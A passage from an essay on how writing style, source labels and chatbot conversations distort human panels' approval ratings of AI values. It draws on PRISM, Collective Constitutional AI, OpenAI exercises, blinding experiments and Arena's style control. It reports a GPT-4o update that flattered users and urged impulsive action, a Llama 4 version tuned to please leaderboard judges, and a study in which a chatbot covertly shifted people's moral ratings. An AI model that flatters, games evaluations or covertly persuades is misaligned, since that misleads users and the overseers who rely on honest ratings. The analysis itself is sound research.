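For example, graders give essays higher marks when the handwriting is easier to read. In the model of Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), ease affects a judgement when someone experiences it, attributes it to something relevant to the judgement, and interprets it in that context. The graders seem to go wrong at the second step by attributing the ease to the quality of the work. Greifeneder and colleagues report that when researchers told graders that legibility affects how easy an essay feels to read, handwriting no longer influenced the marks, which suggests the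 graders did not want it to count.

A crossed design can show whether a feature changes the ratings. An organizer should then show raters the measured effect and ask whether they would want it to count, because raters may misjudge what influenced them, as the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study did.

Both conditions are necessary. The first prevents a rater's embarrassment from being enough to discredit a sound judgement. For example, a rater might feel petty for marking down an insulting refusal, even though the insult was a good reason to do so. Without the second, the organizer alone would decide what is relevant and could dismiss a panel's sincere concern about rudeness as noise.

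#### A kind tone and factual accuracy

If raters judge the same false claim about ginger and cancer to be more accurate when the reply is kind, the higher rating is a distortion, because kindness has no bearing on whether ginger treats cancer. Few people would defend that rating after seeing the two versions together.

Here, the researcher assigned the tone independently of the claim, so raters who know this have no reason to treat warmth as evidence of accuracy. A rater might believe that kind people take more care over facts, and that could be reasonable about doctors. To apply it to an AI outside an experiment, raters would need to know how warmth relates to accuracy in that particular model.

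#### A kind tone and respectfulness

A kind tone can legitimately raise ratings of how respectfully the model treated the user because, on both Buss's and Calhoun's accounts, tone is part of respectful treatment. Most raters would agree that it should affect their ratings.

The answer changes if the question is about someone else. In the prompt about the manager who wants to avoid hiring women, a reply could be considerate towards him while helping him to discriminate. Its tone bears on whether the model respected the manager, but hardly on whether it respected the women who applied. Buss recognizes that very polite behaviour can hide disregard for a person's interests. Raters who gave the reply high marks for respecting the applicants because it was courteous to the manager would be repeating the first kind of mistake.

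#### Hedged wording and competence

Raters who judge a model less competent because it writes "I am not sure" are a less clear case. Competence could mean knowledge of the subject or the ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge. An honest hedge is evidence of less knowledge but better judgement of its limits, so it could justify a lower or a higher rating.

Two models might each answer 60% of a set of hard questions correctly, with one saying it is unsure and the other saying it is sure. Raters who see only the text may wrongly conclude that the second model knows more. The inference is reasonable, because people who sound sure often do know more, but raters would probably abandon it after seeing that the models were equally accurate. If the confident model had been right 90% of the time, the same ratings would have been justified.

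The test works better with a narrower question, such as whether a response contains factual errors. A hedge is not a factual error, so if cautious wording led Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers to report more errors, it distorted their judgement.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

Whether a style effect meets the first condition depends largely on how precisely the organizer words the question. Almost everything about an answer, including its length, layout and charm, is relevant to "Which answer is better?", so few style effects on an overall ranking would meet the condition. Those effects can still mislead a developer who treats the ranking as a judgement of values. Asking about values separately makes the test easier to apply, although separate questions barely helped Wu and Aji's crowd workers.

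Style and substance may also be too closely connected to separate. The phrase "as most adults already know" implies that the man is ignorant or childish, which is a claim as well as a tone. A rater who objects to it could be responding to either, so the test can't isolate tone until someone finds a version that humiliates him without implying anything about him.

Raters can also disagree about which influences on their judgment they would reject. Half a panel might decide that warmth shouldn't affect their view of a moral recommendation, while the other half believes that good advice has to be kind. An organizer could report the two groups separately, but the test wouldn't show which was right.

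Finally, a rater may accept that tone affects their scores but object to how much. Someone might be content for a sneering tone to lower a reply's score by five points out of 100, but dismayed to learn that it had lowered it by twenty. Tone is relevant to the question, so the effect doesn't meet the first condition, yet most of it is unwanted. Organizers could ask raters beforehand how much they want tone to count, then compare that figure with the effect they measure.

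## How inflated approval misleads about values

If style affects raters' scores more than the raters would want, a developer who treats the scores as a judgement of the AI's values may draw the wrong conclusion. How wrong depends on the claim, since some claims hold even when every score is too high and others fail after a small change in the AI's prose.

### The argument from approval to acceptable values

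A developer who cites a panel's approval as evidence of acceptable values relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The panel saw answers that fairly represent how the model behaves.
2. The panel's members rated those answers favourably.
3. They did so because they accept the values in the answers, including any values that the tone expresses.
4. The members fairly represent the people whose acceptance matters.

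The conclusion is that those people find the values in the model's behaviour acceptable.

Style effects weaken premise 3, which concerns why people gave their ratings. A larger or more varied panel would strengthen premise 4 but not premise 3, because everyone on the panel could still rate an answer higher for its prose.

The conclusion may be true even if premise 3 is false. The panel might have accepted the same values in plain prose, but the developer can't tell from the ratings. Premise 3 is usually partly true, since most raters respond to both substance and style. The developer needs to know whether style affects the ratings enough to change the conclusion.

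### Two policies and an approval bar

Suppose a developer is choosing how a model should reply when people ask whether they have behaved badly. Under policy P, the model gives its own verdict, while under policy Q it sets out the considerations and leaves the verdict to the person. A panel rates answers written under each policy from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and the developer has promised to use only a policy that averages at least 4.5.

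| How the answers are written | Policy P | Policy Q | Higher score | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in plain prose | 4.0 | 4.4 | Q | Neither |
| Both polished, adding 0.8 to each | 4.8 | 5.2 | Q | Both |
| Only P polished, adding 0.8 to P | 4.8 | 4.4 | P | P |

If polish raises approval of both policies by the same amount and doesn't make them harder to tell apart, the developer can still say that the panel prefers Q to P, and by how much. But the developer can't say that the panel accepts either policy, because both would have failed in plain prose.

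When only P's answers are polished, the comparison between P and Q is also wrong. P scores higher than Q and passes the bar, although neither policy has changed. The claim that Q falls short is still correct, because polish hasn't raised Q's score.

Claims that approval has changed over time are as unreliable as claims that it meets a threshold. If a developer tested a plain-spoken model last year and a polished one this year, approval could rise by 0.8 even if both models had the same values. Comparisons between groups of raters are more reliable. If older members rate P higher than younger members do, and both groups read the same answers, polish can't explain the gap unless it affects one group more than the other.

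The approval threshold also depends on style. If a developer chose 4.5 because people usually give that score to well-written answers they find acceptable, the threshold would be unfair to plain answers. One remedy is to include a few reference answers that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, written in the same style as the rest, and judge the policies against them.

Rankings and pairwise comparisons don't require raters to judge whether an answer is acceptable, so polish distorts the order only if it raises approval of some answers more than others. However, a ranking can't establish that any answer is acceptable, because the best of four may still be bad.

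In practice, the answers people compare are quite likely to differ in polish. An answer that weighs several considerations is usually longer than one that gives a verdict, so a policy can affect style as well as content. Developers can also tune one version of a model to please its judges, as Meta did with a chat version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard.

### What participants judged in real exercises

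*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise run by Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants read short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, all on statements rather than on a model's answers.

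The PRISM dataset, which Chen and colleagues analysed, contains participants' general views as well as their ratings of answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked with language models. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values in some conversations and controversial subjects in others. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

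The participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise ranked answers without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI inferred from the rankings which rules the participants would want, proposed changes to the Spec where the rankings disagreed with it, and adopted some of those changes. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues reported a follow-up with 982 participants, 685 of whom had taken part in the original exercise. For each of 140 original prompts, participants ranked three answers: the earlier panel's favourite, one that a language model had rewritten to meet criteria earlier participants had written or rated for that prompt, and one that it had rewritten only to be more helpful and clearer.

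| Exercise | What people judged | Participants | Control of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Written principles | 1,002 | No answers to control; researchers edited some statements |
| Kirk and colleagues | Answers in their own conversations | 1,396 | Models told to write about 50 words; regression afterwards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Four answers to each set prompt | About 1,000 | None described |
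| Hitzig and colleagues, follow-up | Three answers to each set prompt | 982 | One rewrite for helpfulness and clarity, with no separate result |

#### How far PRISM controlled style

Kirk and colleagues instructed models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing people's preferences. This reduced the differences in length but didn't remove them, since some models didn't follow the instruction. In their regression on answers to opening messages, answers scored 2.7 points higher for every 100 extra characters, 2.6 points higher if they ended with a question, and 9.0 points lower if they were refusals. Chen and colleagues' later analysis also found that longer answers scored higher and refusals lower.

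Numbered or bulleted lists were associated with scores 7.2 points higher, and line breaks with scores 10.8 points lower. A list normally contains line breaks, so the net difference from a single unbroken paragraph was about −3.6 points. Raters seem to have preferred lists to other text with line breaks, but not to a short paragraph.

Style can affect a model's average score even though the seven features in the regression explained only 5.6% of the variation in individual scores. Much of that variation came from differences between people. In a few cases, several people rated the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one model answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", one person gave it 71 and two others gave it 17. Such disagreements average out over a large panel, but a bonus that a model regularly gets for its style remains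 in its average score.

Participants' own priorities are another reason not to treat an overall score as a judgement of values. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, while alignment with their values averaged 54, with wide disagreement. Many of these raters openly wanted good writing, so it was reasonable for them to reward it, but a developer would be mistaken to treat their scores as approval of a model's values.

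#### What the 2026 follow-up could have measured

If the rewrite for helpfulness and clarity had often beaten the original answer, OpenAI could have roughly estimated how much better presentation adds to approval, although such a rewrite can change the substance too. Hitzig and colleagues report no separate result for it. They pooled the three answers and found that the one that better met the participants' criteria won a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

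The criteria therefore capture part of what people prefer. The rest includes disagreement between raters, noise and possibly style. Hitzig and colleagues collected criteria because, as they acknowledge, rankings alone would leave length, nuance, specificity and confidence as plausible explanations for a preference. But the original participants rated and wrote their criteria after ranking the answers. Nisbett and Wilson's students were poor at identifying what had influenced them, so some of these criteria may be respectable reasons for a preference that began with how the answer was written.

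### Voting on principles

Voting on written principles avoids much of this problem because voters aren't judging an answer whose style could sway them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a related argument, that people can understand and debate a written list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowd workers. People can also vote on tone directly. Participants in the Anthropic exercise supported statements about being respectful and friendly, so a developer can see that they want a friendly model without that preference raising the scores for other qualities.

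A well-phrased principle may still have an advantage over a clumsy one in a vote, since wording influenced agreement in Skylark's studies. Huang and colleagues removed statements that were too badly phrased to understand and rewrote others. This probably made the vote fairer, but it also gave the researchers some influence over how persuasive each statement sounded.

They chose among the statements with a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the product of the estimated levels of agreement in the two groups:

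*group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree*

The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agree with it. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the statement scores only 0.475. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, but this measure gives the smaller group some protection.

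#### Approval without seeing the application

Participants can approve a principle without knowing how training on it will affect a model. They voted for "Choose the response that is most friendly", which sounds harmless, and it became one of the principles used to train the model. They could not have known that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, as Ibrahim and colleagues later found. Some might have withdrawn their support if they had seen a friendly model hedge about whether the Moon landings happened.

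The demand for objectivity also had consequences that voters may not have expected. Huang and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's own. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model also declined more often to give opinions on political questions. Both behaviours fit a reasonable reading of "as unbiased and objective as possible", and a person could welcome one and dislike the other.

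The researchers also had to turn the statements participants had voted on into training instructions, which could change their meaning. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many answers could meet the original standard, but the instruction favours the most respectful answer, even if another is more useful.

PRISM offers some evidence that people's general views are a poor guide to how they judge particular answers. Before the conversations, participants rated how much each quality mattered to them, and afterwards they rated how much it had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Someone might say that safety is very important and then hardly consider it when choosing. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people struggle to state their preferences in the abstract, and that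 a quality such as safety is irrelevant to many conversations, in which case the general view could still be sincere.

A vote on principles therefore makes premise 3 safer, because people have judged the values directly, but it removes the support for premise 1, because the voters have seen no behaviour. The developer must show separately that the model follows the principles as the voters understood them. Huang and colleagues did not test this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a specific principle.

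General ratings of the finished models are unlikely to reveal differences in their values. Huang and colleagues had crowd workers talk with two models at once and choose the better answer at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The models trained on the two sets of principles were only two Elo points apart on helpfulness, practically a tie. They were 22 points apart on harm, which means raters would be expected to split about 53 to 47 between them. Raters saw little difference between models that answered the Moon landing question in opposite ways, presumably because few conversations raised such questions.

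Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour so that they can connect principles to outcomes. OpenAI described pilot studies in early 2025 in which about 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules. Showing both addresses the gap between principle and application, but it also means that writing style can influence people's judgements again. Organizers who add examples need to write them in a consistent style, or people may vote for the principle whose example reads best.

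### When approval becomes a training target

An inflated score may mislead a developer only once, but the problem can grow if the developer trains on the scores, because the model learns the manner that raters reward. The next panel then approves of the model's answers partly because of that manner, and the developer may take the higher approval as evidence that the model's values have improved.

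In the example above, a model that follows policy P could gain 0.4 points by switching to Q, or 0.8 by polishing its prose. Training on approval therefore rewards polishing more than switching. Once P's answers average 4.8, they meet the required score, and the developer has less reason to ask whether another policy would be better.

An update to GPT-4o shows how rewarding approval can contribute to bad behaviour in a widely used product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, the company wrote that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

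OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made other changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested separately. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

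Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable results.

This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The model's advice changed as well as its manner, since urging someone to act on impulse is bad advice in any tone. Users were also rating answers addressed to themselves, which outsiders might have judged more harshly. Still, the case shows that approval ratings can look good while a model's conduct gets worse.

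A more detailed rating form doesn't remove the incentive. Hitzig and colleagues can score an answer by how many of the participants' criteria it meets, but they warn that training on this score could encourage long answers, or ones that meet the criteria only superficially. Keeping the people whose ratings train a model separate from the panel that validates it isn't enough either. This stops the model from learning the quirks of particular panel members, but if both groups like warm, confident prose, the panel will reward the manner the model learned from the other group's ratings.

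### Conversations that change the panel's standards

A panel's standards can also change if its members talk with the model before they judge it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral ratings. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and gave them eight short descriptions of dubious conduct, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

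Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and then talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the conversation was about the act. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. In the other four rounds, a different chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

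| Conversation | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had argued for, by half a point when it argued for leniency and by more than a point when it argued for strictness. The chatbots had a weaker and less consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people were unaware of the persuasion, but a person could notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot.

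The evidence for the immediate shift is stronger than the evidence for the lasting one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate the same act again. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift in the rounds with unrelated conversations, using acts initially rated above or below 5. Those ratings did not change significantly straight after the conversations, but the high ones had fallen two weeks later, so some of the later movement towards leniency may have had nothing to do with the chatbot.

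Another weakness of the comparison is that participants in the unrelated conversations did not discuss the act. Five minutes of careful thought might change a rating even if nobody argued for a side. A chatbot that discussed the same act without trying to persuade would have been a better comparison. The sample was also small, young and mostly well educated.

Style probably doesn't explain the result, because Teng and colleagues told both chatbots to be respectful, neutral, calm and concise. Only the persuasive one had to give reasons for changing a moral view. If a panel's standards shifted in this way, its approval could still be a sincere response to the substance of the answers, so premise 3 would hold. But premise 4 would be doubtful, because the panel would no longer represent a public that had not had the same conversations.

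Ordinary models don't usually have instructions to shift people's moral ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that panel members who chat with one will change their standards. A model could still push people consistently in one direction without being told to, for example by excusing most of what they tell it. A change of mind isn't always a distortion, since people may revise a hasty judgement after hearing a good argument, but it is more worrying when the model under review has chosen which arguments they hear.

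Organizers can check for such a shift by surveying members before any conversation, as PRISM did, and asking the same questions afterwards. They could also have a second panel judge the same answers without talking to the model. If the two panels disagree, the conversations may have affected the members' standards, although taking part in a conversation could also change how people rate it.

### Language, education and culture

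There is little direct evidence on whether style affects some groups of people more than others. Wu and Aji's experts judged serious errors more harshly than their crowd workers did, which might suggest that education offers some protection, but the experts may just have read more carefully. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants' self-rated knowledge of a topic didn't help.

PRISM shows that approval varies by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. People in different regions may have liked different styles, but they may also have disagreed with the answers or asked about different subjects. Some of the differences could also be chance, because rankings from small groups are unstable.

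Participants' written comments suggest that people differ a good deal in the manner they prefer from a model. Some wanted one that "is human-like", while others wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human". Several asked for short or even blunt answers. The comments don't show whether these preferences vary with nationality or education.

The large studies are poorly suited to showing how language background affects people's ratings of a chatbot's style. PRISM included only English speakers. OpenAI's participants had to read English, although they could explain their rankings in their native language. Huang and colleagues worked only with US adults and chose not to break down the votes by demographic group. Teng and colleagues ran their conversations in Chinese but did not vary the chatbot's manner. Someone reading in a second language might rate elaborate prose lower because it is tiring,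 or higher because it sounds expert, and none of these studies tested which is more common.

Researchers could start with the existing PRISM data, which link every score to the rater's country, education and level of English. Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of length and layout for all raters together, but researchers could run the same regression for each group. Other languages would need new experiments, because translating an answer can change its style. German, for example, has a formal and an informal word for "you", so a translator has to choose a level of familiarity that the English doesn't specify. Researchers therefore can't assume that a bonus of 0.8 for polished English applies to a German version of the same answer.

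## Hiding who wrote the answer

If raters don't know where an answer came from, their opinion of its source can't affect their ratings. Hiding the source is called blinding. It takes little effort and works fairly well against bias for or against a source. It does much less to reduce the influence of style, because raters still read the same prose.

### What an organizer can hide

An organizer can remove three different errors by hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the text, which company or model produced it, and what the researchers hope to find.

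Hiding whether a human or an AI wrote the answer keeps raters' general attitudes to machines out of their ratings. Some raters distrust moral advice from a computer whatever it recommends, and others are impressed that a computer can give any at all.

Hiding which company or model wrote an answer keeps reputation from affecting the ratings, which matters most when a panel compares rival products. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. ChatGPT persuaded people less when the researchers had told them it was politically biased. A panel member who has heard similar accusations might likewise mark down an answer they would accept from an unnamed model.

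Hiding a study's hypothesis from raters keeps them from slanting their ratings to help or resist the organizer. If a company tells a panel it hopes to show that its model shares the public's values, some members may rate the model generously out of courtesy. Aharoni and colleagues hid the purpose of their study while participants rated the moral explanations. They also hid their hypotheses from the two assistants who later classified participants' comments, because coders can be biased too. An organizer can tell a panel honestly what its general task is without saying which policy the developer prefers.

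Members of a stakeholder validation panel usually know they are there to judge an AI, so AI authorship is the hardest of these facts to hide. An organizer could mix in answers written by people and tell members afterwards, but many organizers will only be able to hide the model's name and the preferred result.

### What blinding leaves in the text

Participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues preferred GPT-4's moral explanations without being told who had written them. Only 2.5% guessed a non-human source, and 153 of the 286 thought that undergraduates had written all the explanations. However, blinding could not remove the influence of GPT-4's prose, because participants still read it.

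The simple model of a rating needs another term to show this:

*rating = response to substance + response to style + response to the believed source + noise*

Blinding affects only the third term and doesn't always reduce it to zero. Raters who aren't told the source may assume one, as the 153 participants did when they credited GPT-4's work to students.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, with and without names, and tended to favour their own. Most of this self-preference was present when the names were hidden. Showing the names weakened it slightly, although the change was statistically significant for only one judge. The paper suggests that the judges were responding to features such as style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Human raters have no answers of their own to favour, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over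 to them, but the experiment shows that a preference based on the text can persist when names are hidden.

### Why blinding can raise approval

People may approve of an AI's answer more when they don't know that an AI wrote it. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, raters had to guess the source of each response. They agreed less with responses they attributed to an AI, regardless of who had written them. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations on non-moral questions, 0.31 on impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 on personal ones. On personal dilemmas, the difference was significant in the set with davinci-002's responses but not in the set with davinci-003's.

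These figures don't prove that suspecting an AI lowers agreement, because the raters made their own guesses about who wrote each response. Someone who found a response repellent might have concluded for that reason that an AI wrote it. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people who like an AI's judgement may be reluctant to credit the AI with it. To measure the effect of the belief, researchers have to randomly assign labels that identify each text's author as a human or an AI.

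#### Swapped labels on literary texts

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used *Exercises in Style*, a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus 99 times, each in a different style. They chose 30 of his versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version in each of the same styles. Then 556 people each read five pairs and picked the text from each pair that better matched the intended style.

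One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name. Each participant saw only one kind of labelling, which made the manipulation hard to notice. Thirteen language models did the same task.

| What the judges saw | People who chose GPT-4's text | AI judges who chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
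| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, although the texts were identical. Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions, and the correct labels removed that preference. The labels affected the AI judges about two and a half times as strongly, so replacing a human panel with language models would not avoid the problem.

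The labels named Queneau as well as marking his text as human-written, so some of the effect on people may come from his fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and found a similar bias, but only among AI judges. The task was also about literary skill. People might care more whether the author is human when the text tells them how to treat their sister, or less if the advice is plainly good.

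#### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

When raters choose between two labelled texts, the result can't show whether the AI label hurts one or the human label helps the other. Garcia and colleagues discuss an earlier advertising experiment on human favouritism that separated these effects by giving each participant only one kind of text.

Ten professional writers at a large consulting firm and ChatGPT-4 wrote advertisements for five products and messages for five campaigns, such as one to encourage recycling. A person wrote some of the texts alone, and the AI wrote others alone. For the rest, one wrote a first draft and the other decided on the final version. About 1,200 people rated the results. A third of them were not told who wrote the texts, a third were told about the four methods but not which one had produced each text, and a third were told how each text had been made.

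People who weren't told who wrote the texts preferred those over which ChatGPT-4 had sole or final control. Learning that a professional had written a text without AI raised satisfaction with it by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and raised the amount people would pay for it by roughly a fifth. Learning that an AI had been involved made no significant difference. The researchers called this favouritism towards humans and found no evidence of aversion to AI. But only about 100 people rated each combination of text and information about who wrote it, so the experiment could have missed a small negative effect of disclosing AI involvement.

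The distinction matters when a panel sees only AI answers. Hiding AI authorship will raise approval if people penalize AI. If they only reward work they know to be human, hiding it may change nothing, because none of the answers would have received that reward anyway. The label experiments provide fairly good evidence that blinding helps AI text when it is compared with human text. The evidence that blinding raises approval of AI answers judged on their own is weaker, and comes mainly from the guesses raters made in the study of moral dilemmas.

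### How style gives the source away

Raters can also work out the source themselves. After Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one response in each pair, 80.1% of participants identified it more than half the time, and a typical participant was right on about seven pairs in ten. Success varied by topic. For the T-shirt at a funeral, 81% identified the computer's response. For a case of arson, 58% did, which was not reliably better than guessing. Age, education and recent experience with language models made no significant difference, although few participants used such models often.

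The text contained clues to its source, but hardly any participants used them until they had a reason to look. The question that the researchers asked after the blind ratings helped keep participants unsuspecting, because it offered various kinds of students and "some other source" as options and didn't mention computers. Panels today may be more suspicious, because people see AI text much more often than they did at the time of the study.

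Garcia and colleagues gave raters a harder task by showing them responses one at a time. Raters identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71% when it was davinci-003, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers made davinci-002's responses shorter and rougher, accuracy fell below 60%, but raters still agreed less with responses they believed were AI-written.

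Practised readers are much better at recognising AI text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that expert annotators working in several languages distinguished human from AI text with an average accuracy of 87.6% over about 9,000 examples. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), a majority vote of experienced users correctly classified all 60 articles in a test that paired human journalism with articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A panel that includes many heavy users of AI may therefore recognise AI answers even when their authorship is hidden.

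### Recognizing a particular model

Hiding a company's name helps only if raters can't recognize its model, and there is little direct evidence on whether lay raters can. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, researchers who tried to tell two models apart by reading were right only 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier they built, described in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), picked the right model out of five 97.1% of the time.

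Language models can now identify a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They were right for at most 35% of texts from eight other developers, and usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Texts therefore contain a lot of information about their source, but people seem to pick up far less of it than software does.

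Some clues to who wrote an answer are easy for anyone to use. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked professionals to compare unlabelled work by several models and by human experts. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone. They acknowledge that graders may still have inferred the source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An organizer can delete a name without changing the rest of the answer, but would have to rewrite the text to remove a model's stylistic habits.

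Familiarity with a model probably also helps readers recognize its writing. One of the experienced ChatGPT users was worse at spotting Claude's articles than GPT-4o's. That reader relied heavily on words typical of AI but had never used Claude, and so didn't know which words it tends to use. On a panel, the members who use a model every day may be the ones who recognize its answers, and they presumably have a better opinion of it than most people.

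If some panel members recognize the model in a blind test, the average rating falls between what the panel would give if nobody knew the model and what it would give if everybody did. Suppose that knowing the model's name would raise a member's score by 0.5 points and that 40% of the panel recognizes it. The average then rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points. Organizers can check for this by asking members, after the last rating, who they think wrote the answers and how sure they are. If most members name the right model, organizers should treat the ratings as labelled.

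### Blind or labelled ratings

Blind ratings estimate how people respond to the text itself, while labelled ratings estimate how they will respond when they use the product. Outside a study, people generally know that they are talking to an AI and which company runs it. Their trust in the company would bias a test of the prose, but it is part of the reaction a developer needs to predict. A survey label still only roughly imitates use, since it can't reproduce months of experience with a model.

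Suppose the developer who promised to adopt only a policy that averages at least 4.5 out of 7 hides its name from a randomly chosen half of the panel. That half gives the answers an average of 4.8, while the half that sees the company's name gives the same answers 4.3. The answers pass only when people don't know which company they come from, so improving them may not solve the problem. If the results were reversed, the company's good reputation would be raising the score of answers that people don't much like. If polished prose adds 0.8 points to every score, it raises both averages equally, so comparing them won't reveal its effect.

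Blind ratings are usually enough when a developer is choosing between two policies for the same model, because the company's name would be the same on both sets of answers and its effect should mostly cancel out. Blind ratings are also better for comparing models from different companies, if the aim is to learn whose answers people prefer. Labelled ratings suit a public body that wants to know whether residents will accept advice from a particular chatbot on its website.

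An organizer needs both blind and labelled ratings when someone plans to claim that the public accepts a model's behaviour, because that claim could be about the behaviour or the product. Both also help when a company's reputation is changing quickly. A scandal could make last year's labelled ratings obsolete, while the blind ones would still show how people responded to the text.

It is best to collect the two kinds of rating from separate, randomly assigned groups, as the experiments on literature and advertising did. If the same people must give both, the blind ratings have to come first. They may then stick to their earlier scores to be consistent, which would make the label seem to matter less than it does.

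## Correcting ratings for style by statistics

Style still affects blind ratings. To correct for this without changing the answers, an organizer can measure their style, estimate how much each feature affected people's choices and subtract that amount. Researchers call this style control. Its best-known user is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the public voting site whose votes Wen and colleagues used to train one of their models.

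### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer in a blind vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ignores votes cast once the names are known. It also discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model identify itself. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded in July 2025 that these accounted for less than 4% of votes.

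Arena converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every AI model a single number for its strength:

*log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B*

The odds are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If A wins 50% of votes, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. If A wins 60%, the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.405.

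Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Voters compare each AI model with many others, so the method can compare two models that have rarely been paired. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions. Arena then converts the strengths to the same point scale as Wu and Aji's Elo ratings.

A model's strength in this equation covers everything that makes people choose its answers, including their style.

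### Adding a term for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, added a term for style to the equation:

*log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + g × z*

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *g* is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, the difference is

*z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)*

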